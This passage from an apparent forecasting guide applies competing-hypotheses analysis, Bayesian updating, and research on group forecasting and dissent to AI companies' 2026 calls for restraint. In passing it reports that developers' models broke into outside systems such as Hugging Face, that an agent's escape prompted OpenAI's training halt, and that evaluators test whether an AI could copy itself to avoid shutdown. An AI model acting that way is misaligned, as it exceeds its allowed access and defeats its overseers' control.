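Nobody appears to have compared how well employees, investors, advocates and critics forecast developers' conduct on the same questions. A first comparison would be easy to run. If all four groups answered the same 20 questions, differences in their average forecasts would show up quickly, because everyone would face the same outcomes. Finding out which group was right would take longer, because with 20 unrelated questions near 50%, the share of events that happen will often differ from the expected share by 10 points or more through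 luck alone.

### Whether warnings help

Telling people about a bias does little to reduce it. In *Perceived Informativeness of Facts*, Fischhoff (1977) described hindsight bias to participants and urged them to avoid it, but they still showed it. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on the death penalty a study on each side of the debate. Telling students to be as objective as possible didn't stop them from favouring the study they agreed with, a form of confirmation bias. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result did help.

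Longer training has worked better. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game that tested them for biases and gave them feedback. The biases included correspondence bias and the tendency to assume that others think as we do. Players' bias scores fell by about a third immediately and were still down by nearly a quarter at least two months later. A training video had a smaller immediate effect. But these scores came from tests of bias, and a person could learn to recognize the test questions without making better forecasts.

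In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that forecasters in the IARPA tournament who were randomly assigned less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who received none, in each of four years. The course warned about biases but also taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates and learn from their scores, so the warnings may have contributed very little. The tournament's questions were about world politics, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial on forecasts about AI companies.

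## Testing competing explanations of the same conduct

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. People can find plenty of evidence that these executives were sincere or insincere, depending on whether they already trust the companies. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes and to give it more weight than evidence against it. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that is supposed to counter this bias.

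### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a career CIA officer, described the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work. He thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop when it does. But most of this evidence may fit other explanations equally well. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps distinguish between the explanations.

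His procedure has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, ideally with a group of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each hypothesis.
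4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Go down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how much the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you don't favour.
8. Name future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

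Heuer uses the example of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his invented table, Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis, because he might promise to hold back and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents help distinguish between the hypotheses, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

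### The calls for slower development

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. According to Homeland Security News Wire, he proposed putting independent safety reviewers inside AI companies, then agreeing on industry-wide safety standards in democratic countries, and eventually reaching global agreements. He also proposed strict limits on AI chip exports. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

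Here are four explanations, with a short name for each:

- **Own cost:** the companies will slow down even if it costs them business and their rivals carry on.
- **Conditional:** they will slow down, but only if something binds their rivals to do the same.
- **Advantage:** the calls are meant to win customers, political goodwill or rules that hurt competitors.
- **Exposure:** the companies are reacting to their recent security failures and the legal trouble these could bring.

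These explanations overlap, since a chief executive can fear lawsuits and also want to hurt a competitor. An analyst can keep them separate by treating each as the *main* explanation. The executives may have had different reasons, so a careful analyst would make a table for each company. For brevity, the table below covers Anthropic and OpenAI together.

Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet. His example is deception, which leaves little evidence when done well. The same applies to the advantage explanation, because a company that called for restraint to hurt its rivals would be unlikely to admit it.

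### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

The best-documented follow-through is on access for outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees the access described earlier, which lets them publish without the company's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they also got company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them like colleagues. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

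Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), called thezvi in earlier sections, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI chooses what each assessor can see depending on the project. OpenAI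 said the agreements honoured the White House accord, but it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

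*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but SecureBio's don't give it full editorial control. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments there, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting.

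### The table

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe a common version of ACH in which each rating runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ratings count towards the total. These ratings are illustrative:

| Evidence | Own cost | Conditional | Advantage | Exposure | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
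| Rivals agreed with Amodei within a day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| The calls followed a summer of break-ins by the companies' own models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Both companies plan to sell shares to the public | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Anthropic committed itself at once only to outside evaluators | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both companies released new models later in September | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
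| OpenAI halted training for 11 days and shelved a model | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | Yes |
| Anthropic let METR publish without its approval | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had pledged | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | **−3** | **−1** | |

On this scoring, exposure is the most likely explanation. The two items that don't separate the hypotheses are the ones commentators mention most. Altman and the others gave up nothing by agreeing with Amodei, so their agreement, like Saddam's statement, fits every hypothesis. The share sales could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives both companies a motive to look responsible and a motive not to slow down. But the companies would probably be planning the sales whichever explanation were true.

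Several of the other ratings are debatable. OpenAI's halt and the shelved model count against the conditional explanation because OpenAI acted before anything bound its rivals. They count more heavily against the advantage explanation because they cost money. OpenAI's November agreements also count against the conditional explanation because OpenAI didn't match the access Anthropic had already given METR. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are a pilot leading to something better, in which case these ratings would change.

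The sensitivity check in step 6 shows that the result is fragile. If OpenAI halted its training because it couldn't safely continue, and shelved the model because it didn't work well enough to sell, that row is weak evidence about the company's motives. Without it, the conditional, advantage and exposure hypotheses tie at −1. Small differences in how harshly people grade can also change the result. An analyst who rated METR's freedom to publish as *highly* inconsistent with exposure would get a tie between exposure and conditional. Mandel and colleagues point out that two analysts who agree on the evidence can rank the hypotheses in opposite orders simply because one uses −2 more readily than the other.

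### Predictions with dates

Heuer's last step is to say what would change the conclusion. A forecaster can go further and write down a prediction for each explanation, with a date on which anyone can check it:

| Explanation | Prediction | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Own cost | Anthropic or OpenAI delays a large training run for safety reasons, with no new incident and no similar step by a rival | 30 June 2027 |
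| Conditional | At least two developers sign an agreement that limits training and lets outsiders verify it | 31 December 2027 |
| Advantage | Anthropic or OpenAI publicly opposes, or seeks an exemption from, a bill that would limit its own training | 31 December 2027 |
| Exposure | After six months without disclosing a new break-in, OpenAI has let its outside assessments end without replacing them | 30 September 2027 |

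Some of these predictions could fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since Congress, for example, may never consider a suitable bill. A forecaster can account for this by writing down how likely each prediction is if its explanation is true and if it is false. Suppose the own-cost explanation starts at 4%, and its prediction has a 70% chance of coming true if the explanation is right and 10% if it is wrong. A success would raise the explanation only to about 23%, and a failure would lower it to about 1%. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 88% after a success or 25% after a failure.

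### The same table with probabilities

Heuer mentions a refinement that comes close to Bayes' theorem. Instead of a plus or minus, the analyst can write in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. All that remains is to multiply the probabilities in each column, multiply again by how likely the hypothesis was at the start, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. For hypothesis $H_i$ and items $E_1$ to $E_n$,

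$$P(H_i\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=\frac{P(H_i)\prod_j P(E_j\mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\prod_j P(E_j\mid H_k)}$$

To keep the comparison simple, replace the ratings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The two items that don't separate the hypotheses cancel out. For the other six, from top to bottom, exposure gets

$$0.9\times0.7\times0.5\times0.7\times0.3\times0.7\approx0.046$$

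and conditional gets

$$0.5\times0.7\times0.7\times0.3\times0.7\times0.3\approx0.015$$

The evidence is therefore three times as probable under exposure as under conditional. What follows depends on the starting probabilities:

| | Own cost | Conditional | Advantage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH score | −3 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Start: all equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Result | 9% | 21% | 7% | 63% |
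| Start: past conduct | 10% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Result | 4% | 53% | 4% | 39% |

With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' theorem and ACH agree on the most likely explanation. But there were good reasons to favour the conditional explanation before September. Amodei had said in a January interview that he would back a pause if every competitor paused too, and both companies had rewritten their safety frameworks to depend more on what rivals did. A forecaster who starts with 60% on the conditional explanation and 15% on exposure still finds the conditional explanation more likely after seeing the evidence. ACH has no step that takes starting probabilities into account. An analyst could add the January interview as another row, but if it fits all four hypotheses reasonably well, it will get no negative ratings and won't affect the score.

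The other difference is that ACH scores ignore supporting evidence. The timing of the calls, just after a summer of break-ins, is the best evidence for the exposure explanation. Martin names the Hugging Face break-in first among the reasons for the change of mood. But the timing row contains no negative ratings, so deleting it would leave every ACH score unchanged. In the Bayesian calculation, deleting it would lower the probability of the exposure explanation from 39% to 27%.

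Mandel and colleagues give a starker example. One hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because its negative rating is −1 rather than −2. But with the probabilities used here, the evidence is two and a half times as likely under the first hypothesis.

Heuer ignored support because he thought a hypothesis could fit any amount of evidence and still be false, while one contradiction might be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A claim about why Altman agreed with Amodei isn't universal, and almost nothing OpenAI does could refute it outright. ACH also favours vague hypotheses, because one that allows for almost any conduct will rarely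 get a negative rating.

The Bayesian version multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the items of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true. OpenAI's halt and the break-ins clearly aren't independent, since an agent's escape led to the halt. Adding up negative ratings has the same problem. The probabilities are also no more certain than the ratings they replaced, though other people can see exactly which number they disagree with.

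The explanations matter to the example question only as far as they imply different forecasts. Suppose the chance of a qualifying halt in 2027 is 60% under own cost, 30% under conditional, 10% under advantage and 50% under exposure. The forecast is then 38% if the starting probabilities come from past conduct and 44% if they are equal. Knowing which of the two leading explanations was right would move the forecast to 30% or 50%, but changing the starting probabilities moves it by only about six points, because both explanations keep some weight either way. The running example stays at 41% because that figure already includes the shelved model, the halt and METR's access, so using them again would count them twice.

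### Experiments on ACH

The US and British governments recommend analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in their handbooks for analysts. The US handbook claims that ACH has proved highly effective, but Mandel and colleagues note that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

Their own experiment is the most direct test on professionals. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One had just completed ACH training and had to use the method, while the other was trained afterwards and could work as it liked. The analysts read about a region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which of them one detained person had, then estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the correct answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and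 31%.

| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. Karvetski and Mandel later described the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate. That is a bit strong, because differences as large as those in the first two rows would arise by chance about one time in seven if ACH had no effect. A safer conclusion is that ACH didn't help and may have done some harm.

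ACH helped analysts recognise which traits were informative, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance, but they didn't use this knowledge when estimating probabilities. In the group without ACH, analysts who were better at spotting the informative traits also gave more accurate probabilities, while there was almost no such relationship among ACH users. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the method makes people concentrate on rating each item and then leaves them with a poor rule for combining the ratings.

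A simple correction worked much better. If an analyst gives four probabilities that add up to 120%, such as 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the correction subtracts five points from each to bring the total to 100%. Adjusting everyone's answers reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Forecasters can make the same correction to their probabilities for Amodei's motives.

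Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined what the same analysts had written down while working. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in that study, 80% of the analysts without ACH training had put the information into an ACH-style table anyway. Most of the ACH group ignored the rule about counting only negative evidence. The two groups were therefore working in similar ways, which may be one reason why the differences were small. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users were also less likely to use the relevant base rates, as one would expect, since the method has no step for them.

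Critics have objected that real analysts never get such exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check described in words like "likely" and reports from two informants with Admiralty grades, which rate reliability and credibility. The researchers compared each participant's answers with the answers implied by that person's own numerical translations of the words and grades.

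ACH did not significantly affect whether the two probabilities added up to 100%, how well they matched Bayes' theorem, or whether people chose the suspect type they had rated more likely. Both groups were also far too cautious. Their answers averaged 13 points away from 50%, while their own assumptions implied 33 points. The six cases formed three pairs, each with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions. People using ACH were slightly less consistent within a pair (a difference of 22 points, compared with 18 for the other group, $p=0.051$).

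ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If someone thinks an informant is right half the time, that informant's claim that the suspect is a gang member should count equally for both hypotheses. Participants instead treated such a claim as support for the hypothesis it named, and gave it about a third of the weight of a perfectly reliable claim. A forecaster could make the same mistake with an anonymous post claiming that Altman never meant his pledge.

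### Experiments on confirmation bias

These studies didn't test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the problem it was designed to solve, because participants had no reason to favour one tribe at the start. Lehner and colleagues (2008) did test this, and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts. However, they had only 24 participants in four groups, so Karvetski and Mandel advise caution about both results. Whitesmith (2019) used a scenario from intelligence work and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence.

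In a legal version of the test, Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students investigate a suspect who appeared guilty. Some learned ACH and others only read about cognitive bias. Dhami and colleagues report that both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and that they reached similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

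Dhami and colleagues tested the table's layout on 161 students and staff at a British university. Each received 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with two hypotheses. The researchers chose the items so that people who counted only supporting evidence would pick hypothesis A, and people who considered contradictions would pick B.

| Layout | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses across the top, as in ACH | 62% |
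| Hypotheses down the side | 39% |
| Paragraphs of text | 67% |

Putting the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns seems to have helped, perhaps because people could then read all the evidence about one hypothesis along a single line. Heuer's layout, which does the reverse, did about as badly as plain text. This was a single experiment with two hypotheses, and it tested only one feature of ACH, but the change is easy to make.

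Dhami and colleagues then gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Of these, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66% balanced supporting and contradicting evidence. So the bias ACH is meant to correct may be less common among analysts than its designers assumed. But the participants had no stake in the answer. Someone who has publicly argued for years that Anthropic is or isn't sincere may find this balance much harder, and the experiment can't show whether ACH would help them.

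Mandel, Karvetski or Dhami took part in all the studies described here except those by Lehner, Whitesmith and Maegherman. The studies without them also didn't find that ACH helped professional analysts, so the result is less likely to be specific to one group of researchers.

### The case for keeping ACH

Defenders of ACH can reply that accuracy isn't the only goal. Heuer recommends it for controversial questions because the table records what the analyst considered and how they reached their conclusion. He also argues that it makes people consider explanations they would otherwise have missed, and that colleagues can use the table to find exactly where they disagree.

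The evidence for the audit trail is mixed. A completed table shows which evidence and hypotheses an analyst considered, but it may not show how they reached their conclusion. Most of the British analysts departed from the scoring rule, and those using ACH were less likely than the others to reach a final conclusion that matched their own preceding judgments. Heuer also tells analysts who disagree with the table to add whatever factors they left out. This is sensible advice if followed honestly, but a stubborn analyst could keep adding rows until the table supports the hypothesis they prefer. Dating each row when it is added would at least make this visible.

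The claim about widening the set of explanations is harder to assess, because the experiments with analysts and graduates supplied the hypotheses in advance and participants could not add their own. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. That research supports the need for his first step, but not his claim that the step meets this need. Dhami and colleagues leave the use of such tables by groups to future research.

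Researchers could fairly easily test whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) widens the set of explanations people consider. They could present groups with a company's unexplained decision, such as a sudden delay to a model, and ask some to use ACH and others simply to discuss the decision before listing possible explanations. Once court documents or former employees revealed the reason, the researchers could count how many groups in each condition had listed it.

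## Organising dissent and combining forecasts

The methods so far have produced estimates from 20% to 46% for the example question. Three colleagues with such different views would probably talk until they agreed on a number. The conversation might improve their forecast, but they might also agree before anyone had mentioned the most useful evidence.

### Why groups agree too early

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) give the example of three people choosing between A and B. Together, the three know seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B. If all three know the four facts for B, but nobody knows more than three of the facts for A, each will arrive preferring B. In their experiment, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. 83% of the groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the information,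 but only 18% did when different members held different facts.

People who speak in turn can also copy each other for good reasons and still be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this an information cascade. Suppose a halt is as likely as not, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right two times in three. If the first two both say "no halt", the third should say the same even if her own clue suggests a halt, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group never hears the remaining clues. The chance that the first two clues are both wrong is one in nine.

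The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a more famous explanation, "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to avoid conflict. *Beyond Fiasco*, a reappraisal of his model, notes that later research challenged the model's validity. Cascades and unshared facts can mislead even a group whose members are happy to argue.

The easiest precaution is for everyone to write down a probability and their reasons before anyone speaks. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand, but add that the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies.

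### Devil's advocates and red teams

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the decision it is about to make. In dialectical inquiry, a related method, half the group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two halves debate.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion. Both led to better recommendations and assumptions, but people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and keener to work together again. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, then compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Only groups that used one of the two forms of dissent did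 significantly better than that average.

According to De Dreu and Weingart, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. The evidence on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better is less consistent. Dialectical inquiry had brought out better assumptions in the 1986 study, but *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better recommendations. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy on groups whose members held different facts, as in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal conflict.

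These experiments measured the quality of decisions, not calibration. A devil's advocate who persuades a group to raise its forecast from 10% to 30% has improved the forecast only if 10% was too low.

A red team is a separate group that looks for flaws in a forecast. For the example question, an organiser could give the red team the evidence but not the main group's probability, ask it for its own, and only then have it criticise the main group's reasoning. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of whether this improves forecasts.

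Organised dissent can fail when the dissenters all share the same bias. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA was too complacent. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. A red team made up entirely of people who distrust AI companies would probably have a similar problem.

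### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned dissent is a good substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award. Each participant saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award and appeared either to be sincere or to be playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were the same in both cases.

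Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while sincere dissent led to more varied thinking. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

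These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he mostly compared devil's advocates with no dissent, while Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, and a sincere dissenter better still. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) also found that groups made better decisions when their members really disagreed at the start. Training groups to avoid common mistakes got them to discuss more information but didn't improve their decisions.

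A group that has written down its estimates in advance can identify its sincere dissenters as the people whose estimates are furthest from the middle, and let them speak first. If everyone agrees, the group can invite a dissenter from outside. For example, forecasters who all accept METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled could invite Tadepalli, who has published his doubts about it.

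### Premortems

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in 2007. A leader announces the imaginary failure, everyone independently writes down reasons for it, and the group then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out.

In *The premortem*, Collins describes the evidence for the technique as thin. Klein cited a single study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), and wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%. But the study found that people gave about 30% *more* reasons, and it didn't assess how good those reasons were.

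Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible than brainstorming teams did.

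In four studies with 2,345 people, Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced confidence, but that people doing them tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Participants predicted basketball or American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did premortems were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results.

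None of this shows that premortems make probabilities more accurate. Lowering confidence helps only forecasters who were overconfident and makes the others less accurate. Premortems are also harder to apply to forecasts than to plans, because a probability of 20% can't fail in the way a plan can. If the forecaster who gave the example question 20% imagines only that a halt happened, she will think of reasons for a halt and may raise her number just because those reasons came to mind. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they imagined detailed scenarios. She should therefore do the exercise twice, imagining a 2027 with a halt and then one without, and change her forecast only if she finds something she had overlooked.

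### Anonymous rounds of estimates

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people learn from each other without meeting. Each member of a panel privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. An organiser sends everyone a summary without names, the members revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The final forecast is usually the median. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or abandon a position one has defended.

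*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments on Delphi panels. The panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only a rough guide to how well Delphi panels would forecast what a board will do.

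Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise isn't evidence of accuracy. A panellist might lower her forecast from 46% to 35% because someone pointed out that companies often stop only some of their training, or just because everyone else's forecast was lower. In the second case, the panel loses a dissenting view without learning anything. The organiser can tell which happened by asking for a reason with every revision.

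### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2023 and published it as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Of the 22 participants, 11 were specialists worried about AI and 11 were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments over several weeks. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

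The two sides hardly changed their forecasts. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The relative gap was smaller, but still large, when the institute asked about a less extreme event. For the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Resolving even the best cruxes would narrow the disagreement only slightly. One of the strongest was whether evaluators such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close about one point of the 20-point gap. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the groups put the probability at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

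The failure to converge is still useful to know about before organising another debate, because it showed that neither side had simply been unaware of the other's arguments. However, the institute picked these volunteers because they disagreed, so their stubbornness may not be typical.

Conduct questions should suit the method better, because many of them resolve within a year. Suppose one forecaster gives the example question 46% and another 20%. They might choose as a crux whether any of the three developers will stop some of its training for a week by the end of April 2027:

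| | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% | 65% | 38% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |

These invented numbers are consistent because each forecaster's two later forecasts average out to the present one. A yes would cut the gap from 26 points to 15, but a no would leave it almost unchanged. If the forecasters want a no to be informative too, they need another crux.

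### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on group forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Its questions were closer than business cases are to questions about how AI developers and governments will act. Chang and colleagues cite, for example, the question of whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

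Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report the project's first two years. The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. In the first year, some of those working alone could also see the distribution of other people's forecasts, which resembles a Delphi exercise in which participants don't share their reasons. They did better than people who worked alone without seeing others' forecasts, but worse than teams.

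At the end of that year, the project took the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, and put them in five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2:

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
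| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 8% or 9% in each period. Working in a team improved untrained people's scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last, perhaps because members needed time to find and share news. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, so the benefits of training and teamwork are not additive.

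Talking wasn't the only difference between the teams and the people who worked alone, because teams also got instruction in how to criticise each other's forecasts constructively. And the scores are for individuals, so the advantage of teams could be smaller for a combined forecast. People who work alone make more independent mistakes, which partly cancel when you average their forecasts.

The superforecasters' lead is harder still to explain. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been mere luck. But the project put all of its best performers into elite teams and had none work alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their talent from the benefit of working with each other. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy in the same tournament to open-mindedness, political knowledge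 and frequent updating, among other things.

It is also unclear how much comparison classes, the project's term for reference classes, contributed. They came first on the checklist that trainees learned. In the first year, the project also tested a course that taught people to imagine scenarios and question assumptions. It helped, but significantly less than the course that included comparison classes. However, that course combined several lessons, and Chang and colleagues leave the question of which ones mattered to future work.

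In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the project's victory to training, teams, the selection of superforecasters and finely tuned statistical formulas for combining forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

### Averaging odds

The obvious way to combine probabilities is to add them up and divide by their number. For 20%, 30% and 46%, this gives 32%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. If $n$ forecasters give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the combined probability $\hat p$ satisfies

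$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The 20% came from splitting the example question by whether there is an incident, the 30% from counting past halts, and the 46% from updating that count on later evidence. As odds they are 0.25, 0.43 and 0.85, so

$$(0.25\times0.43\times0.85)^{1/3}\approx0.45,\qquad\frac{0.45}{1.45}\approx31\%$$

The two averages are nearly the same here, but they can differ a lot when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. The ordinary average of the two medians in the institute's adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% has a large effect on the geometric mean, as it does on the logarithmic score, but barely changes the ordinary average.

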